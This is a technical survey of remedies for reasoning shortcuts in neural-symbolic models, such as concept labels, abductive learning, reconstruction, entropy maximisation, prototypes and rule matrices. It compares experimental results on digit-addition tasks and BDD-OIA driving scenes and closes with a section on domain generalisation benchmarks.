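Takemura and colleagues bound the number of labels needed. If there are k shortcuts and each concept has r possible values, a learner that chooses well which concepts to have labeled may need as few as log_r(k + 1) labels, rounded up. With 60 maps and ten digits, log₁₀ 60 ≈ 1.8, so the two labels above are the minimum. In the worst case, the learner needs a label for every concept on which the maps differ. A good strategy is to label next the concept with the largest number of different readings among the remaining maps. This requires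 a list of those maps, which is realistic for a few digits but not for street scenes.

Annotations cost money. Large pretrained models can supply cheaper ones, but they introduce their own mistakes into the training data. Designers can also annotate only the concepts that the model must not confuse. Mixing up two kinds of obstacle may be acceptable if a car has to stop for both, whereas confusing pedestrians with red lights could be dangerous if the rules change. Designers can also save on annotation by comparing each input with a few labelled examples of each concept, known as prototypes, which come up again in the next section.

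### Working out the labels from the rules

*Abductive learning* aims to obtain concept labels without an annotator. Abduction means reasoning from an outcome back to a possible explanation. The extractor predicts the concepts, and a logical reasoner searches for a concept vector that explains the true label and is as close as possible to those predictions. The extractor then trains on that vector as a *pseudo-label*, and the cycle repeats.

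Suppose a digit reader is given images of a 4 and a 5, labeled only with their sum, 9, and outputs 3 and 5. The reasoner could match the label by changing the 3 to a 4 or the 5 to a 6. Each option changes one digit, so the rules give no reason to prefer the right one. If the reader had output 3 and 6, the sum would already have been correct, and the reasoner would have accepted the wrong digits.

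Yang, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis for Abductive Learning and Neural-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*, prove that abductive learning has a lower *shortcut risk* than standard neural-symbolic training, even if the reasoner ignores the prediction and picks at random among the concept vectors that explain the label. This result is weaker than it sounds, because they define shortcut risk as the loss on the true concepts minus the training loss. For the same extractor, the loss on the true concepts doesn't depend on how it was trained, so a higher training loss alone lowers the shortcut risk.

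In the driving example, suppose the extractor is given a scene with only a pedestrian and assigns 0.1 to "pedestrian alone", 0.8 to "red light alone" and 0.1 to both. Its loss on the true concepts is −ln 0.1 = 2.30. Its standard training loss is 0, because all three explanations mean "stop", so its shortcut risk is 2.30. Under abductive learning with random choices, its training loss is the average of −ln 0.1, −ln 0.8 and −ln 0.1, or 1.61, so its shortcut risk is only 0.69, even though the concepts are just as wrong. Further training on this higher loss will push the extractor away from the confident mistake and towards a probability of one third for each explanation.

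Random choices give a shared digit reader some useful information. If the data include all 100 pairs of digits, a digit's true value is the only one consistent with every sum in which the digit appears. A picture of a 4 therefore gets the pseudo-label 4 more often than any other, but only about 14% of the time, compared with about 12% each for 3 and 5. If the only sum containing a 4 is 4 + 5, all ten digits are equally likely as its pseudo-label.

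Improving how the reasoner chooses explanations helps more. Yang and colleagues prove that if the reasoner picks any given wrong concept vector with probability at most κ, and the extractor's confidence is limited, the expected shortcut risk is at most proportional to κ. The rules alone can't ensure that κ is small. One option is to have a separately pretrained model judge which explanation fits the image best, which adds outside knowledge about the concepts.

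Selecting explanations by the extractor's own confidence is riskier, because the extractor may favour a wrong explanation. In *Explanation Selection in Abductive Learning*, Gao and Jiang (2026) analyse a version of abductive learning that weights every valid explanation by the probability the extractor gives it. They show that each training step follows the gradient of Semantic Loss, up to a constant factor. This version therefore has the same best solutions as Semantic Loss, including shortcuts.

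### Keeping different concepts apart

Several remedies need no concept labels because they are meant only to stop the model from merging concepts. The most demanding is *reconstruction*, which adds a second network, the decoder, to rebuild the input from the predicted concepts. Training penalises differences between the rebuilt input and the original. If the first network classifies both 2 and 4 as 3, the predicted 3 doesn't determine which of them the decoder should draw.

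With perfect reconstruction, different digits must have different readings, which leaves 36 of the 60 maps. Reconstruction doesn't rule out consistent renaming, because a decoder can learn to draw a 4 whenever it receives a 3. For some training data, requiring different readings is enough to rule out every shortcut. This is true of the earlier example with the sums 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4, where every shortcut gives the same reading to different digits. But if the digits are 0 to 3 and the only sums are 0 + 3 and 1 + 2, Takemura and colleagues show that eight maps fit even when each digit must have its own reading.

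The benefit of reconstruction also depends on the architecture. An extractor that reads both images together only has to give different outputs for the pairs (4, 5) and (3, 2). Their different sums already guarantee this, so reconstruction rules out none of the 60 maps. For XOR with three bits, where the data contain all eight combinations, reconstruction does help such an extractor, but it still leaves 576 of the 65,536 maps.

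Perfect reconstruction is hard for real images. A handwritten 4 has a slant and a thickness that the concept "4" does not describe, so the decoder needs extra variables for style. If those variables can also encode which digit it is, the decoder can draw the right digit from a wrong concept, and the penalty loses its effect. According to the overview, reconstruction is impractical for street scenes like those in BDD-OIA. Redrawing a pedestrian requires separating the person from the background, which takes bounding boxes or outlines that the dataset may not have. The decoder also makes the model larger and slower to train.

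*Contrastive learning* has a similar goal but doesn't need a decoder. It makes altered copies of an image, such as a slightly rotated digit, and trains the extractor to give the copies the same concepts and other images different ones. It is easier to train than reconstruction, but it isn't guaranteed to reduce the number of shortcuts. Without labels, some of the other images may have the same concepts as the original. If all ten digits are equally common, one in ten of the other images shows the same digit, and the extractor is trained to give those images different concepts too. The problem is worse in driving data, where a large share of the images may show an empty road.

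*Entropy maximisation* is the cheapest of these methods. It averages the predicted concept distribution over a batch of images and rewards a high entropy, which measures how evenly the average is spread over the concept vectors:

H = −Σ_c p̄(c) · log p̄(c)

Here p̄(c) is the average probability of the concept vector c. Suppose four scenes are equally common: an empty road, a red light, a pedestrian, and a red light with a pedestrian. An extractor that outputs only "red light" for the last three has an entropy of 0.81 bits, while the correct extractor has 2 bits. An extractor that swaps pedestrians and red lights also has 2 bits.

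If the situations aren't equally common, the entropy term can favour wrong concepts. Suppose 70% of images show an empty road, 20% a red light, 9% a pedestrian and 1% both hazards. The correct extractor has an entropy of 1.20 bits. An extractor that splits the 30% of images with hazards equally among "red light", "pedestrian" and "both" has a higher entropy, 1.36 bits, but it must give some images the wrong concepts to do so. No theorem shows that entropy maximisation reduces the number of shortcuts. It is most useful against severe concept collapse, when the true concepts are known to be fairly evenly distributed.

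### Limiting confidence

*Smoothing* stops the extractor from being certain about its concepts. In the version that Yang and colleagues analyse, the most probable concept vector for an image can be at most η times as probable as the least probable one. They prove that the expected shortcut risk is then at most

½ · ln(C − KC) + ln η + ½ · ln C

where C is the number of concept vectors and KC is the knowledge complexity defined earlier. Without a limit on confidence, the risk is unbounded.

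The bound limits how confident an extractor can be in a wrong answer, but it doesn't make the right answer more likely. With four concept vectors and η = 10, an extractor can assign probability 10/13 to one vector and 1/13 to each of the others. If the input shows a pedestrian but the extractor assigns 10/13 to "red light", the true concept still has a probability of only 1/13. The probability of "stop" is 12/13, the same as if the extractor had assigned 10/13 to "pedestrian", so training on the labels still can't distinguish the two cases.

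A looser form of smoothing only prevents any single concept vector from having a probability close to 1. This rules out deterministic shortcuts but not mixtures of them, such as the earlier even split between "pedestrian alone" and "red light alone", where each has a probability of 0.5.

### Reading each object separately

A *disentangled extractor* processes each object in the input separately, usually with the same network. An extractor that processes two digits together has 100 possible inputs and 100 possible outputs, so there are 100¹⁰⁰ = 10²⁰⁰ possible maps before training rules any out. If the same network processes each digit separately, it only has to map ten digits to ten labels, which gives 10¹⁰ possible maps. It also can't swap the two digits, which would leave every sum unchanged.

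This restriction holds however long the model trains and needs no concept labels. On its own, though, it doesn't reduce the 60 maps for 4 + 5 and 3 + 2, because no digit appears in both sums. It helps when other examples connect the digits, or when an annotation for one image can also apply to others.

The method requires inputs that contain separate objects and a way to find them. In digit tasks, the two images are already separate. In a street scene, someone has to draw boxes around the objects, or another network has to detect them. If the detector misses a pedestrian, the extractor never receives it. Some concepts, such as heavy traffic, don't belong to any one object. And even a perfect crop of a pedestrian doesn't determine whether the extractor should map it to "pedestrian" or "red light" in the rules.

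### Which remedies work together

Two remedies work well together when each rules out maps that the other allows. In the digit example, six maps remain after labeling 4. If the model must also read different digits as different values, it can't read 3 or 2 as 4 or 5, so only two maps remain, the intended one and one that swaps 3 and 2. Adding the task of predicting which digit is larger rules out the swap, so one concept label is enough instead of two.

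Other combinations are redundant. Once the model has to give both the sum and the product, all four remaining maps keep the digits distinct, so adding reconstruction rules out none of them. Reconstruction and contrastive learning also overlap, since both mainly discourage merging.

Smoothing conflicts with concept supervision, which trains the model to assign a probability of 1 to the correct concept vector, because smoothing caps that probability below 1. With four concept vectors and η = 10, the cap is 0.77, which might be tolerable. With the 100 pairs of digits, the same η caps the probability of the correct pair at 10/109, or about 9%. Designers would have to raise η as the number of concepts grows, which weakens the guarantee.

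It conflicts with reconstruction for a related reason. A decoder needs concepts that identify what is in the image. If the four driving situations are equally common, an extractor that keeps them distinct and is certain about each image passes on 2 bits of information per image. An extractor that gives one situation a probability of 10/13 and the other three 1/13 each can pass on at most about 0.85 bits. Entropy maximisation doesn't have this problem when the concepts are evenly distributed, because it spreads the predictions over the whole batch, and an extractor can do that while being certain about each image.

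Every added term also needs a weight, and according to the overview, combining many terms can make the loss hard to optimise. Those weights are difficult to choose well without concept annotations, because label accuracy can be the same whether or not the concepts improve.

### When training misses the only solution

Even when the count is 1, meaning that no wrong map fits the labels, training can settle on wrong concepts. Gao and Jiang found this by studying which solutions training reaches, whereas He and Li (2025), in *A learnability analysis on neuro-symbolic learning*, study what the data can determine.

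In one example, images belong to class 0 or 1, and the label for a pair of images is the sum of their classes. If both images are from the same class, the sum is 0 or 2, which reveals both classes. If they are from different classes, the sum is 1, which doesn't show which image belongs to which class. Because the same classifier is used for every image, only the true classes satisfy every sum.

Suppose the classifier initially gives each image a probability of 0.7 for the wrong class. For a mixed pair, the two valid explanations are that both readings are wrong, with a weight of 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and that both are right, with a weight of 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. After the weights are rescaled to sum to 1, the wrong explanation has a probability of 0.84. Training on mixed pairs therefore pushes the probability of the wrong class from 0.7 towards 0.84, while training on same-class pairs pushes it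 back.

The outcome depends on the balance between the two. If mixed pairs make up a share ρ of the loss and p is the probability of the wrong class, the forces cancel when

ρ · p² / (p² + (1 − p)²) = p

With ρ = 0.98, this holds at p ≈ 0.51 and p ≈ 0.98 (and at p = 0, the correct solution). A classifier that starts above 0.51 ends up 98% sure of the wrong class. With ρ = 0.90, the threshold rises to about 0.57, and below ρ ≈ 0.83 no starting point leads to the wrong class. In Gao and Jiang's experiments with pictures of cats and birds, 25 of 96 runs ended with every class reversed at ρ = 0.98, and none did at ρ = 0.90.

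In this failure, the classifier gets the sums of same-class pairs wrong, so it is not strictly a reasoning shortcut, and anyone who checks those pairs separately will notice it. Reweighting can also help a neural-symbolic model here by giving the same-class pairs more influence.

Wrong concepts that do fit all the labels are harder to correct. Gao and Jiang prove that if any two valid explanations of the training data differ in at least two concepts, training can become stuck on one of them. This happens once the extractor's predictions satisfy all the constraints with a probability above ½. To switch its prediction for a concept, the extractor would have to pass through a state where two values of that concept are equally likely. At most one of them can fit the constraints for any given values of the other concepts, so the probability of satisfying all the constraints would be at most ½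 in that state. With small enough steps, training never lowers that probability, so the extractor can't reach that state. The two sums in the digit example meet the two-concept condition, because changing the reading of one digit always requires changing its partner. The proof covers a simplified model with fixed image features, but it suggests that concept labels, or a second task, should be in place from the start of training.

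## Does a remedy that works for one neural-symbolic method work for another?

In theory it should, because DeepProbLog, Semantic Loss and Logic Tensor Networks share the same deterministic solutions when each set of concepts determines one label. A requirement that leaves only the intended deterministic solution for one method therefore does the same for the others. Marconato and colleagues trained all three methods on XOR and digit addition with every combination in the data, and processing each object separately removed the shortcuts for all three.

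The methods no longer respond alike to remedies when combinations are missing from the training data. The same 2023 paper compares several remedies on such data, and most helped one method but not another.

### Sixteen pairs of digits

The comparison uses MNIST-EvenOdd, the version of digit addition in which models can confuse even and odd digits. Apart from the order of the digits, its 16 training pairs make eight sums:

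- 0 + 6 = 6, 2 + 8 = 10, 4 + 6 = 10 and 4 + 8 = 12
- 1 + 5 = 6, 3 + 7 = 10, 1 + 9 = 10 and 3 + 9 = 12

Suppose the model reads 0 as some digit t. To get the sums right, it must then read 6 as 6 − t, 4 as 4 + t, 8 as 8 − t and 2 as 2 + t. These readings all lie between 0 and 9 only if t is at most 5, so there are six ways to read the even digits. There are also six ways to read the odd ones, which makes 36 maps. (The paper gives 49, but direct counting gives 36.)

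The count predicts what each remedy should do. A label for 4 forces t to be 0, which fixes all the even digits, and a label for 9 fixes all the odd ones. Marconato and colleagues therefore supplied concept labels for just these two digits. If reconstruction or entropy maximisation keeps different digits apart, two maps remain, the intended one and one that swaps even and odd digits, sending 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 to 5, 7, 9, 1 and 3, and 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 to 6, 8, 0, 2 and 4.

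The table gives label F1 followed by concept F1, averaged over ten runs. All the models read the digits separately.

| Remedy | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1 / 0.1 | 99.3 / 0.2 | 98.1 / 0.3 |
| Reconstruction | 79.8 / 0.1 | 99.5 / 0.1 | 76.3 / 0.0 |
| Entropy | 98.1 / 0.1 | 99.4 / 0.1 | 81.9 / 53.9 |
| Concept labels for 4 and 9 | 84.9 / 0.1 | 99.3 / 21.5 | 98.1 / 0.2 |
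| Reconstruction and entropy | 75.4 / 0.2 | 99.6 / 0.1 | 97.9 / 38.1 |
| Reconstruction and concept labels | 84.0 / 1.9 | 99.3 / 61.5 | 98.1 / 0.2 |
| Entropy and concept labels | 91.9 / 88.0 | 99.4 / 41.5 | 98.2 / 98.6 |
| All three | 95.4 / 96.2 | 99.5 / 47.2 | 98.1 / 98.5 |

Marconato and colleagues treat a concept F1 below about 95 as a sign of a shortcut. By that standard, no remedy worked on its own for any method. Combining entropy with concept labels worked for Logic Tensor Networks and nearly worked for DeepProbLog, which needed reconstruction as well. No combination worked for Semantic Loss. The best one for it, reconstruction with concept labels, left the other two methods with almost every digit wrong.

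Concept labels should complement entropy, because they exclude the even-odd exchange that entropy allows. They should also have been enough on their own, since they leave only the intended map. Yet labels alone had hardly any effect on DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks. Both had a concept F1 near zero, so they must have misread even the 4s and 9s.

Training may have gotten stuck on a wrong map early, as Gao and Jiang's analysis predicts for a simplified model. Tuning could also be the cause. The researchers chose the settings by label performance on validation data, as is usual in this field. Logic Tensor Networks already scored 98.1 on the labels with every digit wrong, so the label scores gave no reason to prefer a setting that improved the concepts.

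Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025) repeated the comparison in *Right for the Right Reasons: Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts via Prototypical Neurosymbolic AI* and found much the same pattern. Entropy with concept labels gave a concept F1 of 0.96 for DeepProbLog and 0.98 for Logic Tensor Networks, but only 0.31 for Semantic Loss.

With entropy alone, DeepProbLog's concept collapse was 0.70, which means it used only three of the ten digits. Two of the 36 maps do this, one using 2, 4 and 6 and the other 3, 5 and 7, and both get every digit wrong. So the entropy term did not spread the readings out, which is all it is designed to do.

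### Why the methods respond differently

Methods that share the same best solutions may still reach them differently in training. DeepProbLog and Semantic Loss are the closest pair. In their paper on continual learning, Marconato and colleagues point out that DeepProbLog's reasoning layer affects the extractor exactly as the Semantic Loss does.

The difference probably comes from the separate network that Semantic Loss uses to predict the label. In these experiments, that network received the extractor's raw scores for all the digits, which carry more information than the top-scoring digit alone. It can therefore output 12 for a picture of 4 and 8 even when the predicted digits don't add up to 12.

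This would explain why the label F1 of Semantic Loss never fell below 99, whatever the researchers added. It would also explain the concept F1 of 21.5 with labels for 4 and 9, which is roughly what a model scores if it reads only those two digits correctly. If DeepProbLog reads 4 correctly but 8 as 6, it gets the sum wrong, so learning to read 4 also pushes it to correct its reading of 8. With Semantic Loss, the label network can still output the right sum when 8 is misread, so only the penalty pushes the model to read 8 correctly. Marconato and colleagues also suspect that this extra layer's flexibility is the reason.

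Logic Tensor Networks differ from both in their logic. As *Logic Tensor Networks* (2020) explains, DeepProbLog counts the ways a statement can be true, whereas fuzzy logic computes the truth of a statement from the truth of its parts. Suppose the digits in two images sum to 9, and the extractor gives each image a probability of 0.5 for 4 and 0.5 for 5. The readings "4 and 5" and "5 and 4" each have a probability of 0.25. DeepProbLog adds these to get 0.5, while fuzzy logic with the default operators gives 0.25 + 0.25 − 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.44. Both methods give 1 to a reading that is certain and fits the sum, but their gradients differ before training reaches that point. An added penalty with a given weight can therefore determine the outcome in one method and have little effect in another.

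The choice of operator affects accuracy even without shortcuts. In *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, Takemura and Inoue (2026) trained models on digit addition with several versions of the fuzzy "and". Digit accuracy was 91.7% when "and" multiplied the truth values and 82.9% when it took the smallest one. When "and" takes the smallest value, only the least true part of each statement receives a gradient, so the network learns less from each example.

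### A second task

Adding a second task did help all three methods. Marconato and colleagues tested this on a smaller problem, with the training pairs (0, 1), (0, 2) and (1, 3). The models predicted the sum, the product or both.

If they predict only the sum, two maps fit, and the wrong one reads 0, 1, 2 and 3 as 1, 0, 1 and 4. If they predict only the product, 1 and 3 can change places, and 2 can be any digit because it only ever appears multiplied by 0. Together the two tasks leave just the intended map, since the wrong map for sums would turn 0 × 2 into 1 × 1. The table gives concept F1:

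| Trained on | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Product | 37.6 | 76.1 | 78.1 |
| Both | 99.8 | 99.8 | 98.3 |

The scores for the product alone fit this analysis. Semantic Loss and Logic Tensor Networks always got one of the four digits wrong, presumably the 2.

In theory, using either two tasks or two concept labels leaves a single map, but only using two tasks worked for every method. This is probably because a second task makes wrong concepts produce wrong labels, and all three methods already train on labels, whereas concept labels enter through a separate term whose weight has to be chosen. With two tasks, even Semantic Loss learned the right digits, although its label network could in principle have compensated for wrong ones. However, three pairs of digits are a much easier problem than sixteen, and the comparison did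 not include a second task on MNIST-EvenOdd.

### Anchoring each concept to a labelled image

Andolfi and Giunchiglia propose a remedy that needs very few labels and fits into existing methods. A network f turns each image x into a vector. For each concept value c, such as the digit 4, they average the vectors of a few labelled images to get a *prototype* μ_c. The extractor then assigns probabilities according to distance:

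P(c | x) = exp(−‖f(x) − μ_c‖²) / Σ_k exp(−‖f(x) − μ_k‖²)

An image whose vector lies close to the prototype for 4 is probably a 4. Training still applies the rules to the unlabelled images, and it also requires the extractor to correctly classify any labelled images left out of the averages.

Expanding the squared distance gives a term ‖f(x)‖² that is the same for every concept and cancels out, so the score for c is 2 f(x)·μ_c − ‖μ_c‖². This is an ordinary linear layer, except that the labelled images determine its weights. An ordinary extractor can group all the 4s together and classify them as 9s. An extractor with prototypes could do so only by giving the labelled 4 a vector far from those of all the other 4s, which is difficult because networks tend to give similar images similar vectors.

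Their theorem relies on this tendency by assuming that all images of a concept lie nearest to the same prototype. Under this assumption, labelling one image per concept rules out as many shortcuts as labelling every image. The assumption is reasonable for handwritten digits, but the proof depends heavily on it.

The experiments used one labelled image for each digit in MNIST-EvenOdd and for each colour and shape in Kand-Logic, the task with patterns of coloured shapes. For comparison, Andolfi and Giunchiglia pretrained ordinary extractors on the same labelled images plus more than 150 altered copies. The table gives concept F1. The last method, CCN+, is a network that satisfies the rules by construction.

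| Task and method | No remedy | Pretrained | Prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-EvenOdd, DeepProbLog | 0.04 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd, Semantic Loss | 0.04 | 0.42 | 0.98 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd, Logic Tensor Networks | 0.05 | 0.39 | 0.95 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd, CCN+ | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.95 |
| Kand-Logic, DeepProbLog | 0.25 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Kand-Logic, Semantic Loss | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Kand-Logic, Logic Tensor Networks | 0.22 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

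Prototypes worked on both tasks for every method, including Semantic Loss, for which the older remedies had failed. On Kand-Logic, pretraining did almost as well, so nearly all of the gain there comes from the labels themselves. The shapes and colours in that task vary little between images. Handwriting varies more, and on MNIST-EvenOdd the prototypes made a large difference.

The comparison with the older remedies is not exact, because the models were given different labels. Models using the older remedies had labels for every picture of a 4 or a 9 but none for the other eight digits, while the prototype models had only ten labelled pictures, one for each digit. Labels for two digits are enough in theory, but the model must then infer the other eight from the rules, and training often fails at that step.

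The remedy becomes less effective when some concepts have no label. Andolfi and Giunchiglia place the prototypes for those concepts at random around the average of the known ones. On Kand-Logic, DeepProbLog's concept F1 fell from 0.94 to 0.65 with one unlabelled concept and to 0.42 with two, compared with 0.25 without the remedy. The other two methods showed similar declines. The remedy therefore transfers well between methods, provided that almost every concept has a labelled example.

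### Writing the rules as a matrix

Takemura and Inoue change the reasoning part and leave the extractor alone. Their method lists every basic statement that the rules mention, such as "the first image is a 2 and the second is a 3". The network gives each statement a truth value between 0 and 1. A vector w contains these values and those of the opposite statements. The rules then become two matrices:

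h = min(1, D(1 − min(1, Q(1 − w))))

Each row of Q lists the conditions of one rule, and D records which statement each rule implies. The result h measures how strongly the rules support each statement. A rule whose n conditions have truth values w₁, …, wₙ applies to the degree max(0, w₁ + … + wₙ − (n − 1)), so truth values of 0.9 and 0.6 give 0.5. To forbid something, the method adds a statement z that means "a rule has been broken" and trains the network to keep z at 0. This is meant to send a gradient from each broken rule directly to the predictions that broke it.

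They tested two kinds of failure. In one task, the training data have labels for every digit except 6. The model also gets unlabelled 6s and a rule that if a picture turned upside down is a 9, the picture is a 6. A model can satisfy this rule without learning anything about 6s by never classifying an upside-down picture as a 9. Semantic Loss did this for all the rotated test images and recognised none of the 6s.

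The other task, MNIST-Half, uses the digits 0 to 4 and starts with four sums: 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4. Three maps fit if the extractor uses only those five digits. The researchers then gave every model the same additional sums. The table shows digit accuracy:

| Method | Unlabelled 6s | Four sums | With 0 + 2 | With 0 + 2, 0 + 3 and 0 + 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network without rules | 0.0% | 21.1% | 26.2% | 30.4% |
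| DeepProbLog | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| DeepStochLog | 97.7% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 1.0% |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 7.8% | 19.1% | 19.1% | 19.1% |
| Semantic Loss | 0.0% | 19.1% | 19.1% | 27.1% |
| NeurASP | 0.0% | 41.1% | 97.4% | 99.3% |
| Matrix method | 92.3% | 41.1% | 68.3% | 99.5% |

DeepStochLog expresses the rules as a probabilistic grammar, and NeurASP passes the network's outputs to a logic solver. Each did best on one task and failed badly on the other. Only the matrix method did well on both, although NeurASP needed fewer sums to reach high accuracy. DeepStochLog scored 96.2% when the unlabelled digit was 9, but 65.6% when it was 6.

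These results are weaker evidence about reasoning shortcuts than they seem. Adding 0 + 2 = 2 determines how to read 2, and therefore 3 and 4, so only the intended map then fits and any later failure is a failure of training. Some models had not fitted the original rules either. The sums 0 + 0 = 0 and 0 + 1 = 1 already determine how to read 0 and 1, which make up about 41% of the test images. A model with a reasoning shortcut would classify those images correctly, as NeurASP and the matrix method did with four sums. DeepProbLog's 0.2% is far below guessing, which suggests a problem with that setup, since DeepProbLog learns ordinary digit addition almost perfectly. A score of 19.1% is what a model gets by classifying every image as a 0.

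The wording of the rules may matter as much as the matrices. In the paper's worked example, the constraint for 2 + 3 = 5 is satisfied only if the network reads a 2 and then a 3. This provides more information than the sum and is close to a concept label. Takemura and Inoue ran NeurASP both with the valid pairs written out and with a general rule for addition. After they added 0 + 2, the version with written-out pairs reached 97.4%, while the version with the general rule stayed at 41.1%.

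The researchers attribute the success of NeurASP and their own method on MNIST-Half to the direct link between each network output and one logical statement. NeurASP has this link but learned nothing about the unlabelled 6s, so they conclude that smooth, differentiable evaluation of the rules is also necessary. They tested their method only on small images of digits and say its value for real scenes remains to be shown.

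### When the model also learns its rules

Concept-bottleneck models, which learn their rules from data, are harder to repair. Bortolotti and colleagues tried the usual remedies on the parity task, where the model decides whether the sum of two digits is odd, and on computer-generated scenes of objects. As they raised the share of examples with concept labels from none to all, both the concepts and the rules improved. Adding entropy, reconstruction, contrastive learning or all three improved neither further, though contrastive learning did reduce concept collapse.

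This result is worse than the theory suggests. On the parity task with all pairs in the data, a model that kept the ten digits apart would have the intended concepts up to renaming. Reconstruction is supposed to keep them apart, and contrastive learning seemed to come close. But a model with low collapse can still send some 4s to one output and some to another, or mix 4s and 6s in both.

Another remedy, *rule supervision*, gives the inference layer the true digits and trains it to produce the right label. It was ineffective on its own, as one would expect, because the parity task has reasoning shortcuts even when the rule is correct.

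They then combined the two kinds of supervision on the biased version of the task, where the training data lack pairs of an even digit followed by an odd one. The table gives F1 scores for a concept-bottleneck model. They scored the rules by feeding the true digits to the learned inference layer.

| Concept labels | Rule supervision | Labels, familiar pairs | Labels, new pairs | Rules, new pairs |
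|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.47 |
| None | Full | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| Full | None | 0.97 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Full | Full | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.69 |

Full concept labels were not enough for the new pairs, because a model can classify every digit correctly and still learn to subtract instead of add. Only the model with both kinds of supervision predicted the new labels well. Even so, its score for the rules was only 0.69, with a standard deviation of 0.27, so it must have learned the rule much better in some runs than in others. A neural-symbolic predictor with fixed rules would have needed only correct concepts to predict the new labels correctly.

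### Real driving scenes

BDD-OIA, the dataset of real driving scenes with 21 concepts, is the hardest test of these remedies. Marconato and colleagues counted more than 10⁶⁹⁰ maps that fit the labels for the actions "move forward" and "stop" alone. They used only DeepProbLog on this dataset because it was the only one of their three methods guaranteed to obey the rules, so the experiment can't show whether a remedy transfers between methods.

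| Model | Label F1 | Concept F1 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| With entropy | 72.1 | 48.1 |
| With concept labels | 68.2 | 60.5 |
| With both | 68.3 | 61.7 |
| Extractor trained on concept labels only | 64.8 | 60.3 |
| CBM-AUC | 70.8 | 62.1 |

Entropy improved the concepts by about nine points without lowering label F1, although entropy alone had not improved DeepProbLog's concepts on MNIST-EvenOdd. Concept labels improved the concepts much more but lowered label F1 by about three points.

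Such a drop in performance is plausible when concepts are hard to recognise. An extractor trained without concept labels can predict any combination of concepts that leads to the right action. Concept labels require it to predict what is in the picture, so if it misses an obstacle, the rules produce a wrong action. Poor annotations add to the problem. Many frames in which the car may turn left have negative labels for the concepts that would permit the turn, and concept labels didn't prevent collapse for that action.

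CBM-AUC, in the last row of the table, shows that a trade-off is not inevitable. It is a concept-bottleneck model that learns some extra concepts without labels and combines all its concepts in a linear layer. It matched the best concept score and nearly matched DeepProbLog's label score, but its answers are not guaranteed to obey the traffic rules.

Prototypes worked very well on digits but did little on street scenes. Andolfi and Giunchiglia annotated 126 images with all 21 concepts and combined prototypes with DeepProbLog. Concept F1 was 0.16, compared with 0.08 for no remedy and 0.05 for pretraining on the same images. The standard deviations were about 0.15, so the improvement could be due to chance. Collapse fell from 0.82 to 0.35, which is better evidence that prototypes had some effect. Prototypes assume that images of one concept lie close together, which is much less plausible for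 street scenes than for digits because two scenes that both contain a traffic light may have little else in common.

Scores on BDD-OIA from different papers aren't comparable. DeepProbLog without any remedy had a concept F1 of 0.394 in the 2023 experiments but 0.08 in those of Andolfi and Giunchiglia. The two groups used different implementations and may have averaged the scores differently. Comparing scores across the papers would make DeepProbLog with prototypes look less than half as good as DeepProbLog without any remedy.

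## Does any remedy for neural networks work across datasets and kinds of shortcut?

No remedy has performed best on every dataset in the large comparisons run since 2020. Several beat standard training by a wide margin when the designers know the shortcut and have enough examples in which it fails. The size of the measured advantage depends heavily on how researchers set up the comparison.

### Standard training with careful tuning

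*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a testbed for *domain generalisation*. In this setting, a model trains on data from several sources, called domains, and then has to work on a domain it has never seen, such as cartoons after training on photographs. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared standard training with eight specialised methods on seven image datasets, including Colored MNIST and the camera-trap pictures of Beery and colleagues. They tried 20 random combinations of settings for each method and test domain, and ran the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

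They also compared three ways of choosing among the 20 trained models. The table gives average accuracy on the unseen domains:

| Model chosen by its accuracy on | Standard training | IRM | Group DRO | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out data from the training domains | 67.0% | 66.0% | 65.5% | 67.2% (CORAL) |
| A training domain left out of training | 63.8% | 62.9% | 61.8% | 64.7% (MMD) |
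| Data from the test domain | 68.9% | 69.2% | 68.4% | 69.4% (MMD) |

CORAL and MMD penalise differences between domains in the network's internal features. No method beat standard training by more than a point under any of the three rules. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attribute the baseline's good performance to a larger network, strong data augmentation and careful tuning, and they say that some rival methods might improve with the same treatment.

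Colored MNIST is the exception. With models chosen on the training domains, IRM scored 51.8% and standard training 52.0%. With models chosen on the test domain, IRM scored 70.2% and standard training 58.5%. A model that used only shape could reach about 75%, because a quarter of the labels are wrong. The search had therefore produced IRM models that relied less on colour, but validation accuracy did not favour them when colour predicted the label in the validation data. On the other six datasets, IRM scored an average of 1.8 points lower than standard training, even with models chosen on the test domain.

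### Do these tests contain harmful shortcuts?

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that in the six datasets other than Colored MNIST, a change of domain alters how the images look but probably reveals little about the label. For example, a sketch of a dog looks different from a photograph of one, but knowing that an image is a sketch doesn't help predict that it shows a dog. A method designed to remove misleading clues therefore has few to remove in these datasets.

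Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that many popular benchmarks lack the harmful shifts they are supposed to test for. On these benchmarks, models with higher in-distribution accuracy also have higher out-of-distribution accuracy, a pattern called *accuracy on the line*. If a shortcut did harm in the test data, models that relied on it more should have higher in-distribution accuracy but lower out-of-distribution accuracy. Good results from standard training on these benchmarks are therefore little evidence that it avoids shortcuts.

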